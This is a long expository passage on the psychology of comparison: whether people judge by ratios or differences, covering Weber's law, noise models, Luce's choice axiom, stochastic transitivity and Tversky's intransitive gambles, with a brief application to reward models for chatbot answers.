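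The examples cannot be the whole explanation. In *Judgments of differences and ratios of numerals*, Rose and Birnbaum (1975) had students judge pairs of three-digit numerals, for which ratios and differences have definite meanings. The students responded by dividing a 100 mm line, with no list of numbers to choose from. Their marks for the two tasks were nearly identical, even though the tasks can order pairs differently. For example, 263 and 196 have a larger ratio than 927 and 761 but a smaller difference. In a second experiment, 18 students first had lessons and tests on the arithmetic of ratios and differences, but being told to judge one or the other still had no detectable effect on their judgments.

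The untransformed line lengths in this study fitted a ratio model reasonably well, while the subtractive model needed a curved judgment function. Rose and Birnbaum still preferred the subtractive model because its scale matched those from earlier studies that used other methods. The ratio model implied that the subjective value of numerals grows faster and faster as the numerals get larger, whereas the earlier studies had found the opposite.

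### Scale convergence and ratios of differences

Preferring the model whose scale agrees with other evidence applies what Birnbaum and Veit call scale convergence, the premise that an item keeps the same subjective value when the task changes, so that only the comparison and the responses differ.

Given this premise, Hagerty and Birnbaum's results for adjectives show that the two kinds of judgment cannot both be taken at face value. A ratio model applied to the "ratio" judgments gave likeableness values of 2.67 for "sincere", 1.45 for "excited", 1.40 for "thrifty" and 0.36 for "mean". The ratio of sincere to mean is then 7.42, close to the 7.50 that people reported. But the same values make the gap between sincere and excited (1.22) larger than the gap between thrifty and mean (1.04), and most people judged the second gap to be larger. Taking logarithms of the four values changes the gaps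 to 0.61 and 1.36, which matches the order most people reported.

That result points to one operation but doesn't show which. To find out, Hagerty and Birnbaum asked 23 students to judge simple "ratios" and "differences" of likeableness, and also to compare those comparisons by judging "ratios of differences", "differences of differences", "ratios of ratios" and "differences of ratios". For a "ratio of differences", a student judged how much more likeable one person was than another, did the same for a second pair, and reported the first difference as a multiple of the second.

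If people judge "ratios of differences" by dividing the first difference by the second, a smaller second difference should raise the answer when the first difference is positive and lower it when the first is negative. For example, 2 divided by 1 is more than 2 divided by 4, but −2 divided by 1 is less than −2 divided by 4. If people instead subtracted the second difference from the first, a smaller second difference would raise the answer in both cases. In the judgments, the effect reversed as it would if people were dividing, and it did so where the two people in the first pair were equally likeable, so that the first difference was zero.

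The students were therefore able to use ratios to compare differences, but they didn't use them to compare single items. Their "differences of ratios" looked almost the same as their "differences of differences", and their "ratios of ratios" also fitted a model that used only subtraction. Veit's *Can people compare stimulus information by a ratio operation?* concludes that people can compare by ratio only when the information comes as differences or distances. Birnbaum's explanation is that a difference always has a zero, when two items are equal, even if the items themselves have none.

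This is how the argument goes beyond Torgerson. When people can judge both ratios and differences of intervals, those judgments fix the sizes of the intervals except for their unit, and a researcher can then check how the intervals combine. Suppose that the interval from "sincere" to "thrifty" is twice some standard interval and the interval from "thrifty" to "cruel" is three times it. If intervals are differences, the interval from "sincere" to "cruel" must be five times the standard:

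( s_A − s_B ) + ( s_B − s_C ) = s_A − s_C

Hagerty and Birnbaum found that values estimated from the "ratios of differences" task agreed, up to a change of origin and unit, with those from the other five tasks when items were compared by subtraction. Exponentiating everything would save a ratio theory but would require two scales within a single task. Birnbaum notes that one could also save it by giving up scale convergence, or by supposing that people reinterpret "differences of differences" as the logarithm of a ratio of ratios. Neither is impossible, so choosing subtraction depends on preferring the simpler account.

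Scale convergence has some support from outside the laboratory tasks. Elmasian and Birnbaum (1984) found that the pitch scale from the subtractive model agrees with the musical scale, on which equal steps are equal ratios of frequency. This agreement makes subtraction more credible as a description of pitch. It also means that the subtractive scale differs from the physical one, and that someone who subtracts pitches on it is comparing frequencies by their ratio.

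### Weights, lengths and a bias towards the middle

Rule and Curtis did not accept the one-operation theory. In 1980 they argued that the methods of analysis might miss a second operation, and in 1981, with Mullin, they reported two different orders for heaviness. They suspected that a person who judges many pairs gradually starts using a medium weight as the standard, whatever the experimenter specifies. To avoid this, they gave each standard to a different group.

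Mellers and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same eight weights, hidden under a table and lifted by rings, but had each of 24 people judge all 64 pairs. Only three people seemed to produce two orders. One of them volunteered that he had numbered the weights from 1 to 8 and calculated his answers. In individual fits with m fixed at 1.47, the one-operation theory did better for 21 of the 24.

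Mellers and colleagues also showed why comparing separate groups can be misleading. They gave new groups one standard each and varied the examples. People who had seen examples up to 4 called the 290 g weight 5.6 times as heavy as one of about 56 g. People who had seen examples up to 32 called it 11.7 times as heavy as one of about 84 g. No scale of heaviness can make 290 g a larger multiple of the heavier standard than of the lighter one, so the two groups must have used numbers differently. This weakens the 1981 result but doesn't fully explain it. Even in the conditions most like those of Rule and his colleagues, Mellers and colleagues did not reproduce the earlier order, and they could not say why.

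Length is a more serious exception. In 1975 Parker, Schneider and Kanow concluded that people use two operations when they compare lengths, and Birnbaum accepts that people may do so. He suggests that a visible length is already a difference between two points, so it has a zero and people can form ratios of lengths. This explanation fits his theory, but he offered it after the result was known.

Later results on length are mixed. Masin (2013), in *On the ability to directly evaluate sensory ratios*, found no ability to judge ratios directly, even for length. But Masin, Brancaccio and Tomassetti (2019), in *Tests of the abilities to judge ratios of extensive and intensive sensory magnitudes*, found that a ratio model accurately fitted judged ratios of length, though not those of heaviness or brightness. The way people handle the stimuli may also matter. Masin and Brancaccio, in *Judgments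 of differences and ratios of subjective heaviness*, report that people judged differences when they lifted weights with one hand and ratios when they used two. This is hard to reconcile with Birnbaum and Veit's heaviness experiment, in which people used both hands and still produced a single order.

### The 2018 reexamination

In all these experiments, researchers asked people for "ratios" or "differences" by name, so confusion about the words or the arithmetic could have affected the answers. Wilson, Morton and colleagues (2018), in *Ratios and differences in perceptual comparison*, did not use these words with participants. People saw pairs of stimuli that differed in brightness, number of dots or circle area, and responded by clicking somewhere along a bar. Feedback showed them the correct place. For some people it depended on the ratio and for others on the difference, but they weren't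 told which.

People learned both relations. The average correlation between a person's responses and the correct ones was 0.94 for ratios and 0.95 for differences. In about half of the individual cases, the relation the person had not been trained on also helped predict the responses. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the perceptual system computes both relations automatically and that Torgerson's conjecture is false for their task.

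In their 2024 experiments, Morton and colleagues checked whether people had merely memorised where to click for each pair. They shifted the correct place for every pair by a small random amount that stayed the same throughout. Someone who memorised the places would learn the shifts too, while someone who had grasped the underlying relation would tend to ignore them. All 51 people whose data they analysed leaned towards ignoring the shifts, 41 of them to a statistically significant degree.

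The same study found a bias towards differences. In its first experiment, 13 of the 20 people trained on differences relied on differences alone, while 28 of the 38 trained on ratios relied on both ratios and differences. People learned ratios of brightness about as well as ratios of length, which counts against the idea that people can use ratios only for lengths and other distances.

These results refute the claim that people can respond to only one relation between two brightnesses. They are weaker evidence about what people do without training. In related work with the same method, people learned to produce the sum of two brightnesses, though nobody proposes that we normally compare things by adding them. Feedback seems able to teach people many smooth functions of two stimuli, so learning one doesn't show that they used it before training.

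Removing the feedback deals with that problem, and the first results seem to favour ratios. In *Spontaneous small ratio production in perceptual comparison task*, Morton, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 47 adults to mark how similar two lengths or brightnesses were, with no guidance on how to compare them. The ratio of the smaller magnitude to the larger accounted for 92% of the variance in average responses for length and 93% for brightness. In *Differences and ratios in free and learned non-symbolic perceptual comparisons*, Morton (2022) also found that this ratio dominated without feedback, though differences contributed.

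A good fit to this ratio is compatible with subtraction. For a smaller magnitude a and a larger magnitude b,

a / b = exp( −( ln b − ln a ) )

The ratio in the data is between physical measurements, so it can hold even if people compare subjective values by subtraction, as Birnbaum proposed. If sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, as Fechner thought, a person could produce exactly these responses by subtracting one sensation from the other and converting the difference into a response through an exponential judgment function.

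### From numerical judgments to choices

The difference rule holds for choices only if people make the same comparison when they choose as when they give a number. This is plausible, but a person asked for a number may reason in ways that a quick choice does not require, as the man who numbered the weights did. The subjective scale must also be the scale of interest. If the subjective value s is the logarithm of weight in grams, a difference rule on s is a ratio rule on grams.

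A further assumption concerns noise. Subtraction gives a difference rule only if the noise in the comparison is the same for weak and strong items. In Thurstone's model with independent noise, let t_i be the standard deviation of the noise in the felt value of option i. Then

P(i over j) = Φ( (v_i − v_j) / √(t_i² + t_j²) )

Now suppose that noise grows in proportion to value, so that t_i = c · v_i. Dividing the top and bottom by v_j, and writing q for v_i / v_j, gives

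P(i over j) = Φ( (q − 1) / ( c · √(q² + 1) ) )

Suppose people compare two options by subtracting one value from the other, and each value has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of c times that value. The probability of choosing an option then depends only on the ratio of the values. With c = 0.1, an option worth 11 beats one worth 10 in 75% of comparisons, and an option worth 110 beats one worth 100 equally often. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for every option, the first figure would be 76% and the second practically 100%, and choices would follow the difference rule even though people subtract in both cases. Birnbaum's tests used average responses, which don't show how the noise changes with value.

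## The case for ratios

People's choices can follow a ratio rule even if they never compute a ratio. This happens, for example, if they subtract one value from the other and the noise in the comparison grows in proportion to the values. The case for ratios therefore depends on whether relative size determines how well people can tell two options apart, not on whether they can judge that one thing is three times another. Researchers have proposed three mechanisms that would have this effect: a logarithmic inner scale, noise that grows with value, and competition between the options.

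### A logarithmic scale with constant noise

The oldest explanation is Fechner's. An option of value a produces an inner response of ln a, and every response has normal noise with the same standard deviation, s. The person compares two options by subtracting one response from the other:

P(a over b) = Φ( (ln a − ln b) / (s√2) ) = Φ( ln(a/b) / (s√2) )

Doubling both values adds ln 2 to both responses, so the difference between them stays the same. With s = 0.25, an option worth 2 beats one worth 1 in 97.5% of comparisons, and an option worth 20 beats one worth 10 equally often. An option worth 11 beats one worth 10 in only 60.6% of comparisons, even though 11 and 10 differ by the same amount as 2 and 1.

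Birnbaum could accept every step of this, because the person subtracts sensations.

### Noise that grows with value

The second mechanism needs no logarithm, only independent normal noise in each felt value with a standard deviation of c times that value. Written with the two values instead of their ratio, the formula for this case is

P(a over b) = Φ( (a − b) / ( c√(a² + b²) ) )

With c = 0.25, the fraction for 2 against 1 is 1 / (0.25 × √5), or 1.789, which gives a probability of 0.963. For 20 against 10 it is 10 / (0.25 × √500), which is again 1.789 because the factor of ten cancels. For 11 against 10 it is 0.269, which gives a probability of 0.606.

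| Ratio of values | Better option wins, logarithmic scale (s = 0.25) | Better option wins, proportional noise (c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| 1.5 | 87.4% | 86.6% |
| 2 | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| 4 | 99.996% | 99.82% |

Proportional noise and a logarithmic scale give almost the same results for hard comparisons. At a ratio of 4, the worse option wins about once in 550 comparisons with proportional noise and about once in 23,000 on the logarithmic scale. With proportional noise, the worse option's chance of winning never becomes vanishingly small, because the noise in the better option grows as fast as its lead. However, a few careless answers would hide this difference.

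Noise that increases with value isn't enough to produce a ratio rule. If the inner response is a count of nerve impulses that arrive at random, its variance, not its standard deviation, is proportional to its average. The average difference between two responses, divided by its standard deviation, is then (a − b) / √(a + b), which gives neither a ratio rule nor a difference rule. Under this formula, 2 beats 1 in 72% of comparisons, while 20 beats 10 in 97%.

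Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, explain that experiments on barely noticeable changes can't identify the mechanism because any smoothly rising response fits Weber's law when paired with suitable noise. They measure sensitivity to a small change as the rate at which the average inner response changes, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Weber's law holds if this sensitivity is proportional to 1/v, where v is the stimulus value. A logarithmic response changes at the rate 1/v, so it fits the law if the noise is constant. A linear response changes at a constant rate, so it fits if the noise is proportional to v. Random impulse counts can also fit if their average is (ln v + h)² for some constant h. The average then changes at the rate 2(ln v + h)/v, and the noise is the square root of the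 average, ln v + h, so the sensitivity is 2/v.

### Competition between the options

Wundt's view that Weber's law comes from the act of judgment has a modern counterpart in models of how groups of neurons compete. In these models, each option excites its own group, and inhibition that increases with total activity suppresses every group. When both inputs double, the inhibition rises too, and the stronger group's advantage relative to the total stays about the same.

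Divisive normalisation is the simplest formula for this. The response to each option is its value divided by the total value of the options on offer, so for two options the responses differ by

a / (a + b) − b / (a + b) = (a − b) / (a + b)

When each value is divided by the pair's total, the difference between the results is 1/3 for 2 against 1 and for 20 against 10, but 1/21 for 11 against 10. If constant noise enters after the division, choices between pairs follow a ratio rule. Many versions add a positive constant to the denominator, which makes the rule only approximate when the total is small. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) point out that neuroscientists have found normalisation in how the brain represents value during choices, as well as in sensation. Normalisation is therefore the most natural of the three mechanisms to extend beyond weights and lights.

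Marcin Penconek's *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* examines whether competition between groups of neurons produces Weber's law in a model that doesn't explicitly divide one option by the total. Penconek simulated a circuit of 1,000 neurons, including a densely connected group of 100 for each of two options. Each group received random impulses at an average rate proportional to its option's intensity. Every neuron received the same inhibition, which increased with the square of the circuit's average activity. The first group to fire at 50 impulses per second determined the choice.

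Penconek ran 5,000 simulations at each of ten intensities, from 2 to 11, with a competitor up to twice as intense. At intensity 6, the competitor had to reach 7.29, an increase of 21.5%, to win 75% of the time. For accuracies of 67% and 75%, the necessary increase grew with intensity in nearly a straight line, as Weber's law predicts. For 85%, the line curved, and the circuit needed relatively larger increases at both low and high intensities. The simulation therefore supports the ratio rule for hard comparisons and counts against it for easy ones. Because Penconek chose some of the circuit's settings, such as its size, arbitrarily, the simulation shows only that such a circuit could produce Weber's law.

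### Luce's choice axiom

Under Duncan Luce's choice axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on the other options available. The axiom yields a ratio rule without any assumption about neurons or noise.

To see how a ratio follows, take a menu that includes a reference option z, and let v_i be the odds of choosing i over z. Then P(i) = v_i · P(z). All the probabilities on the menu add up to one, so P(z) is one divided by the sum of the v's, and

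P(i from the menu) = v_i / (sum of v over the menu)

By the axiom, the odds of choosing i over j are v_i / v_j on every menu that contains both. If three options have strengths of 1, 2 and 3, a person offered all three chooses them one sixth, one third and one half of the time. Removing the weakest leaves odds of 3 to 2 between the others, so the person now chooses the strongest 60% of the time.

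Experiments that offer only pairs can't show how choices change when more options are added. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, note that the classical results for pairs rest instead on Luce's product rule, which requires odds to multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, then A must beat C by 6 to 1, or in 85.7% of comparisons. Thurstone's Case V predicts 86.5% from the same two results, so a failure of the product rule large enough to detect would usually count against both models.

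The similarity arises because Thurstone's theory with Gumbel noise gives Luce's rule exactly. Yellott (1977) proved in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that some other noise distributions also give Luce's rule when people choose between two options, but only Gumbel noise does once they choose among three.

Yellott also found a weaker condition that leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a person chooses one drink from a tray with a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and later chooses one from a tray with five identical copies of each. The chance of choosing coffee should presumably be the same both times. Among Thurstone models with independent noise of the same form for every option, only the one with Gumbel noise guarantees that such chances stay the same for any number of copies.

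Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974), in *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige*, used the axiom to put occupational prestige on a ratio scale, and described earlier scales as essentially arbitrary. The strengths they assigned to occupations still form only a log-interval scale, with an arbitrary exponent. According to Decision Science News, Luce offered the axiom as a simple theory with surprising consequences, so that if a prediction failed, researchers could tell which assumption needed repair.

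Normalisation and Luce's axiom also make different predictions for larger menus. With options worth 2 and 1, the normalised responses differ by 1/3. Adding a third option worth 3 raises the total to 6 and halves that difference, so with constant noise the first two become harder to tell apart. Steverson and colleagues therefore relax the axiom's condition on menus in their account. Someone could follow a ratio rule for every pair of options and still violate the axiom when a third is added.

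### Stevens's power law

The psychologist S. S. Stevens tried to measure sensation directly by asking for ratios. In his method, magnitude estimation, an experimenter assigns a number such as 10 to a reference light and asks people to rate other lights in proportion, with 20 for twice as bright and 5 for half as bright. Stevens found that average ratings follow a power law:

S = k · I^α

The exponent α depends on the kind of stimulus. Zhou and colleagues cite 0.33 for the brightness of a small target and 3.5 for electric shocks to the fingertips. With these exponents, doubling the light would multiply the perceived brightness by about 1.26, and doubling the current would multiply the perceived intensity of the shock by about 11.

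Under Stevens's power law, equal ratios of intensity produce equal ratios of sensation, whatever the exponent. If choices depend on ratios of sensation, they also depend on ratios of physical intensity. Fechner's logarithm doesn't preserve ratios, and Stevens presented his results as a refutation of it.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the power law and Weber's law are compatible. They assume that average ratings reveal the average inner response. If that response is v^α, Weber's law requires noise that is a constant fraction of the response, whatever the exponent. Loudness ratings of 1,000 Hz tones fit this pattern, since their standard deviation stays close to a fixed fraction of the mean over a wide range. The researchers also used discrimination thresholds to reconstruct ratings of sweetness, saltiness, visual contrast and two kinds of loudness. The reconstructions matched the ratings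 well, but the researchers had adjusted the parameters to fit those same ratings, so the match is weaker evidence than a true prediction would be.

The case for ratios is weakest in its assumption that people can report them. Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021) report in *On the difficulty to think in ratios* that fitted exponents for loudness have ranged from 0.24 to 0.85 across laboratories. They suspect that people given a reference of 10 think about distances on the number line. The scale has only ten units for everything dimmer than the reference and no upper limit for everything brighter. Someone who readily writes 1 for a very dark grey may hesitate to write 100 for a grey equally far from the reference in the other direction.

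To test whether people judge brightness in ratios, one study had 20 people rate greys on the usual scale and on a reversed one, where smaller numbers meant brighter. People who thought in ratios would have given mirror-image answers. Instead, the reversed scale produced more extreme ratings for the brightest greys and less extreme ones for the darkest. In another study, 36 people judged how saturated different reds were. When they first said whether a red was more or less saturated than the reference and then gave a number above 10 for how much, their ratings implied an average of 3.8 for the palest red, compared with 0.14 under the standard method. The fitted exponents changed much less, so results can keep the law's familiar shape even when they differ greatly at the bottom of the scale.

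Researchers can also check ratio judgments for arithmetical consistency. If people judge a to be half of b, and b to be half of c, they should judge a to be a quarter of c. Fagot's *A theory of relative judgment* (1978) applied this test to nine published studies of qualities such as brightness, heaviness and odour, and found systematic errors in seven. A looser model, in which each reference stimulus has its own multiplicative bias, had systematic errors in only two. Consistent judgments wouldn't prove that people perceive ratios, because Birnbaum's subtractive theory with exponential responses also predicts them.

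These findings count more against Stevens's scale than against the ratio rule. A person who doesn't know what "three times as bright" means can still pick the brighter of two lights, and Weber's law concerns how reliably they do so.

### Where Weber's law fails

Weber's law holds roughly for many senses, including vision, hearing, pressure, smell and taste, but only within a range of intensities. The largest exception is very weak light. In early brightness experiments, the smallest noticeable change was about 1% of the intensity in good conditions and about 70% for the dimmest lights. Penconek added background activity to the simulated circuit and found that relative sensitivity also fell at low intensities, but by far less.

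Loudness departs from the law more gently, in what researchers call the "near miss". In a 1977 study of pure tones, Jesteadt, Wier and Green found that the increase people needed to be right 71% of the time followed

ΔI / I = 0.463 · (I / I₀)^(−0.072)

where I₀ is the intensity at the threshold of hearing. Under Weber's law the exponent would be zero. With the measured exponent, the necessary increase falls from about 43% at 5 decibels above threshold to about 12% at 80 decibels. That is a factor of 3.5 over a range in which the intensity grows more than thirty-million-fold. The ratio rule is wrong here, but a difference rule on physical intensity would be far worse, because it would require the same absolute increase for a whisper and a shout.

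Food offers a test closer to value, since an animal choosing between sugar solutions is choosing between rewards. In *Weber's Law, the Magnitude Effect and Discrimination of Sugar Concentrations*, Nachev, Stich and Winter (2013) gave six nectar-feeding bats a choice between a feeder with 20% sugar and another with between 8% and 50%. Some pairs, such as 30% with 20% and 20% with 13.3%, had the same ratio of 1.5, so Weber's law predicts equally strong preferences in both. The fitted curves allowed for lapses, which are random choices made regardless of value, because animals sometimes return to the poorer feeder to explore.

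For four of the six bats, a formula with an adjustable exponent fitted better than Weber's law, and discrimination worsened faster at high concentrations than the law predicts. Nachev and colleagues also reanalysed published data on other animals. Hummingbirds deviated from the law in the same direction as the bats, but honeybees and bumblebees deviated in the opposite direction. Relative difference is still a good first approximation for sugar.

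### A noise floor

One simple cause of failure at low values is noise that remains even when there is almost nothing to perceive. Suppose that each felt value has constant noise with standard deviation f in addition to the proportional noise. If the sources are independent, their variances add, and

P(a over b) = Φ( (a − b) / √( 2f² + c²(a² + b²) ) )

Multiplying both values by ten no longer cancels out, because 2f² stays as it is. With f = 1 and c = 0.25, pairs with the same ratio give different results:

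| Pair | No floor | Floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 96.3% | 74.5% |
| 20 against 10 | 96.3% | 95.9% |
| 200 against 100 | 96.3% | 96.3% |

The formula turns into Thurstone's Case V, a difference rule, when both values are very small and the floor dominates, and into the ratio rule when both are large and the proportional noise dominates. With these settings, the two sources contribute equally at a value of 4. Tests of the same person would therefore give good evidence for differences if all the values were below 1, and for ratios if all were above 20. Comparing the rules requires a wide range of values.

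### From weights to the worth of an answer

The evidence on bats and normalisation makes it plausible that people are also sensitive to relative differences when they judge the worth of a chatbot's answer. But unlike weight, worth may have no unit or zero that is independent of people's choices.

The missing zero is the more serious problem. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't need a zero for its rewards, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measuring device. But the predictions of a ratio rule on worth depend on where the zero is. With proportional noise and c = 0.25, an answer worth 11 beats one worth 10 in 60.6% of comparisons. If the true zero is at 9 on that scale, the same two answers are worth 2 and 1, and the predicted figure is 96.3%. "No answer at all" doesn't work as the zero, because a dangerous medical answer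 is worse than none and would need a negative value, which the ratio rule doesn't allow.

Researchers can guarantee positive values by exponentiating scores. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses the ratio form of the Bradley–Terry model, giving each text a positive strength for attributes such as the negativity of an advertisement. Because the zero comes from the formula, a text with a strength close to zero loses nearly every comparison but may still contain some negativity.

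Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, take the further step of treating such strengths as amounts of harm. They had language models look at questions in groups of four and pick the ones where a wrong answer would have the greatest and least consequences. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these judgments and exponentiated the scores to get a cost L for each error, citing Stevens. In their scoring system, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses L, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. A model facing an answerable question should therefore answer only if its probability of being correct is at least

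(L − 2) / (1 + L)

Lei and colleagues recognise that the absolute unit of cost requires a modelling choice. The exponent requires one too. Suppose one error costs 2 and another costs 8, four times as much. If the true ratio is the square of that, 16, the second error costs 32, and the confidence needed before answering rises from 67% to 91%. With a suitably adjusted choice rule, the comparisons would fit both ratios equally well.

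Even if raters obey Weber's law, the pattern of their accuracy depends on which quantity they attend to. If they perceive merit, measured upward from zero, their accuracy for a fixed gap should fall as overall value, the sum of the two options' values, rises. Researchers have tested this prediction on 40 datasets of choices. But a rater might count mistakes, which do have a natural zero. With c = 0.25, this rater would correctly prefer one mistake to two in 96.3% of comparisons, but ten mistakes to eleven in only 60.6%. A one-mistake gap is then easiest to detect between the better answers, the opposite of what a ratio rule on merit predicts.

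## The case for neither

Difference rules and ratio rules combine two values in different ways, but under both, the chance of choosing an option depends only on a single value for each option. Some psychologists and economists think it also depends on how easy the two options are to compare. If they are right, one number per option is not enough to predict people's choices, whatever the link function.

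### Paris, Rome and one dollar

Suppose someone choosing between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome picks each half the time. The same person picks Paris plus a dollar over Paris alone 99% of the time, because the trips are otherwise identical. But a dollar hardly affects the choice between Paris and Rome, so the person picks Paris plus a dollar over Rome only 51% of the time.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) traces this example to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who described it in 1958 using bundles of goods. In a version by the statistician L. J. Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, and still can't when the shop owner brings out an otherwise identical bicycle with a bell. The psychologist Amos Tversky later replaced the bicycles with trips to Paris.

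No difference rule allows these choices. Let F be any strictly increasing link function.

1. The person picks Paris over Rome half the time, so F(r_Paris − r_Rome) = 0.5, and the two scores must be equal.
2. The person picks Paris plus a dollar over Paris 99% of the time, so F(r_Paris+$1 − r_Paris) = 0.99.
3. Rome has the same score as Paris, so F(r_Paris+$1 − r_Rome) must also be 0.99. The person's actual figure is 0.51.

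A ratio rule fails in the same way. Paris and Rome must have equal values, so Paris plus a dollar has the same value ratio to both. The proof relies only on options with the same value being interchangeable, so changing the value scale or the curve would not help.

### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Ordinary transitivity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Researchers use three versions for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons and B beats C in 80%.

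| Condition | How often A must beat C | Models that always satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% | Value gap divided by any measure of difficulty |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | More than 60% | Value gap divided by a distance |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 80% | Every difference rule and every ratio rule |
| Luce's product rule | Exactly 85.7% | Bradley–Terry |

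Each condition in the table implies the ones above it. A difference rule satisfies strong stochastic transitivity because gaps add up. If A scores above B and B scores above C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either smaller gap. With an increasing link, the probability of ranking A above C is therefore at least as high as that of ranking A above B or B above C. Ratio rules also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity because they are difference rules on the logarithm of value.

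Tversky and J. Edward Russo proved in 1969 that strong transitivity is equivalent to an even looser kind of one-scale model, provided no choice is completely certain. In such a model, the probability can depend on the two values in any way, as long as it rises with one and falls with the other. One example is the formula with a noise floor from the case for ratios, which gives each option one number but is neither a difference rule nor a ratio rule on v. A real violation of strong transitivity therefore rules out every one-scale model of this kind.

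### Similar options are easier to compare

Tversky and Russo also tested the idea on prison inmates in Michigan, who judged which of two rectangles had the larger area. In one set of three described by He and Natenzon, two rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and people chose each half the time. People picked the third, slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the other. Strong transitivity requires at least 85% in both cases.

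A 2012 experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer came closer to the holiday example. For each of 21 students, the researchers adjusted a risky and a safer lottery until the student chose them about equally often. They then introduced a lottery that was clearly better than the safer one. Students chose it over the safer lottery 95% of the time but over the risky one only 78% of the time.

Female túngara frogs show a similar pattern when choosing between recorded mating calls. In a 2015 study by Lea and Ryan, the frogs chose call B over call A in 63% of trials and A over C in 84%, but B over C in only 69%. In all three experiments, strong transitivity failed and moderate transitivity held. A 1992 review by Mellers and others, which He and Natenzon quote, found the same in the wider literature, with a few exceptions.

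### Dividing the value gap by a distance

The moderate utility model, which Henry Halff proposed in 1976, keeps one value per option and adds a measure of how hard each pair is to compare:

P(i over j) = F( (v_i − v_j) / d(i, j) )

The distance d is zero only between an option and itself, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than the total distance through a third option. A larger d moves the probability closer to 50%.

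Suppose trips to Paris and Rome have equal value, and adding a dollar to a trip raises its value by 1. Let the distance be 0.4 between Paris and Paris plus a dollar, and 40 between either of them and Rome. If F is the cumulative normal distribution Φ, Paris plus a dollar beats Paris with probability Φ(1/0.4), or 99%, and beats Rome with probability Φ(1/40), or 51%.

Thurstone's full equation, which allows correlated noise, produces such distances. In that model, d is the standard deviation of the difference between the two felt values. If each trip's felt value has a standard deviation of 28.3 and the noise for Paris is independent of the noise for Rome, d is 40. But a sudden longing for French food raises the felt value of both Paris trips, so it mostly cancels when the person compares them. If the noise for the two Paris trips has a correlation of 0.9999, d falls to 0.4.

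Tversky's elimination-by-aspects model reaches a similar result without noise in the values. The person picks an aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely, and rejects any option that lacks it. Aspects that both options share can't decide the choice, so

P(i over j) = (weight of aspects only i has) / (weight of aspects only one of the two has)

A trip to Paris plus a dollar has everything the plain Paris trip has, so it always beats the plain trip. If Paris and Rome each have aspects the other lacks with a total weight of 100, and the dollar has a weight of 1, Paris plus a dollar beats Rome with probability 101/201, or 50.2%.

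He and Natenzon proved that a moderate utility model can fit a set of choice probabilities if and only if they satisfy moderate transitivity. Halff had already shown most of one direction. If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then because the direct distance from A to C is no longer than the detour through B,

(v_A − v_C) / d(A, C) ≥ ( (v_A − v_B) + (v_B − v_C) ) / ( d(A, B) + d(B, C) )

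The right-hand side is a weighted average of the ratios for the two smaller steps, so it can't be below the smaller ratio. A must therefore beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever happens less often.

This model makes more specific predictions than weak transitivity alone. For five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the orderings of choice probabilities that weak transitivity allows. But the model has many more unknowns than a one-scale model. With ten options, it has ten values and 45 distances. Choices among a fixed set of options don't uniquely determine the values, distances and curve, as He and Natenzon note. To predict choices between new pairs, a researcher has to link distance to something measurable, such as the shape of a rectangle.

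### Choices that go in a circle

Moderate utility can't produce a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed five gambles to produce such a cycle.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
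| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble's card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. He expected the same people to notice the larger difference in chance between a and e and take the gamble with the better chance.

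Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Tversky's test rejected weak transitivity for five of the eight. One participant described exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

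Tversky wanted to know whether reliable cycles were possible, not how common they were, so he picked both gambles and people likely to produce them. The results also depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he widened the differences in the chance of winning, and eight did when he narrowed the differences in prize.

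Researchers still dispute what Tversky's experiment established. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that it remained controversial because his analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) found no consensus that any situation produces systematic violations of transitivity, partly because random errors can also produce a cycle of preferences.

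Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to using weak stochastic transitivity as the test at all. They describe a student who meets his adviser three times a week. The adviser chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two times in three. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearest place. Her choices look irrational overall, but her preferences are transitive every day and only their order changes.

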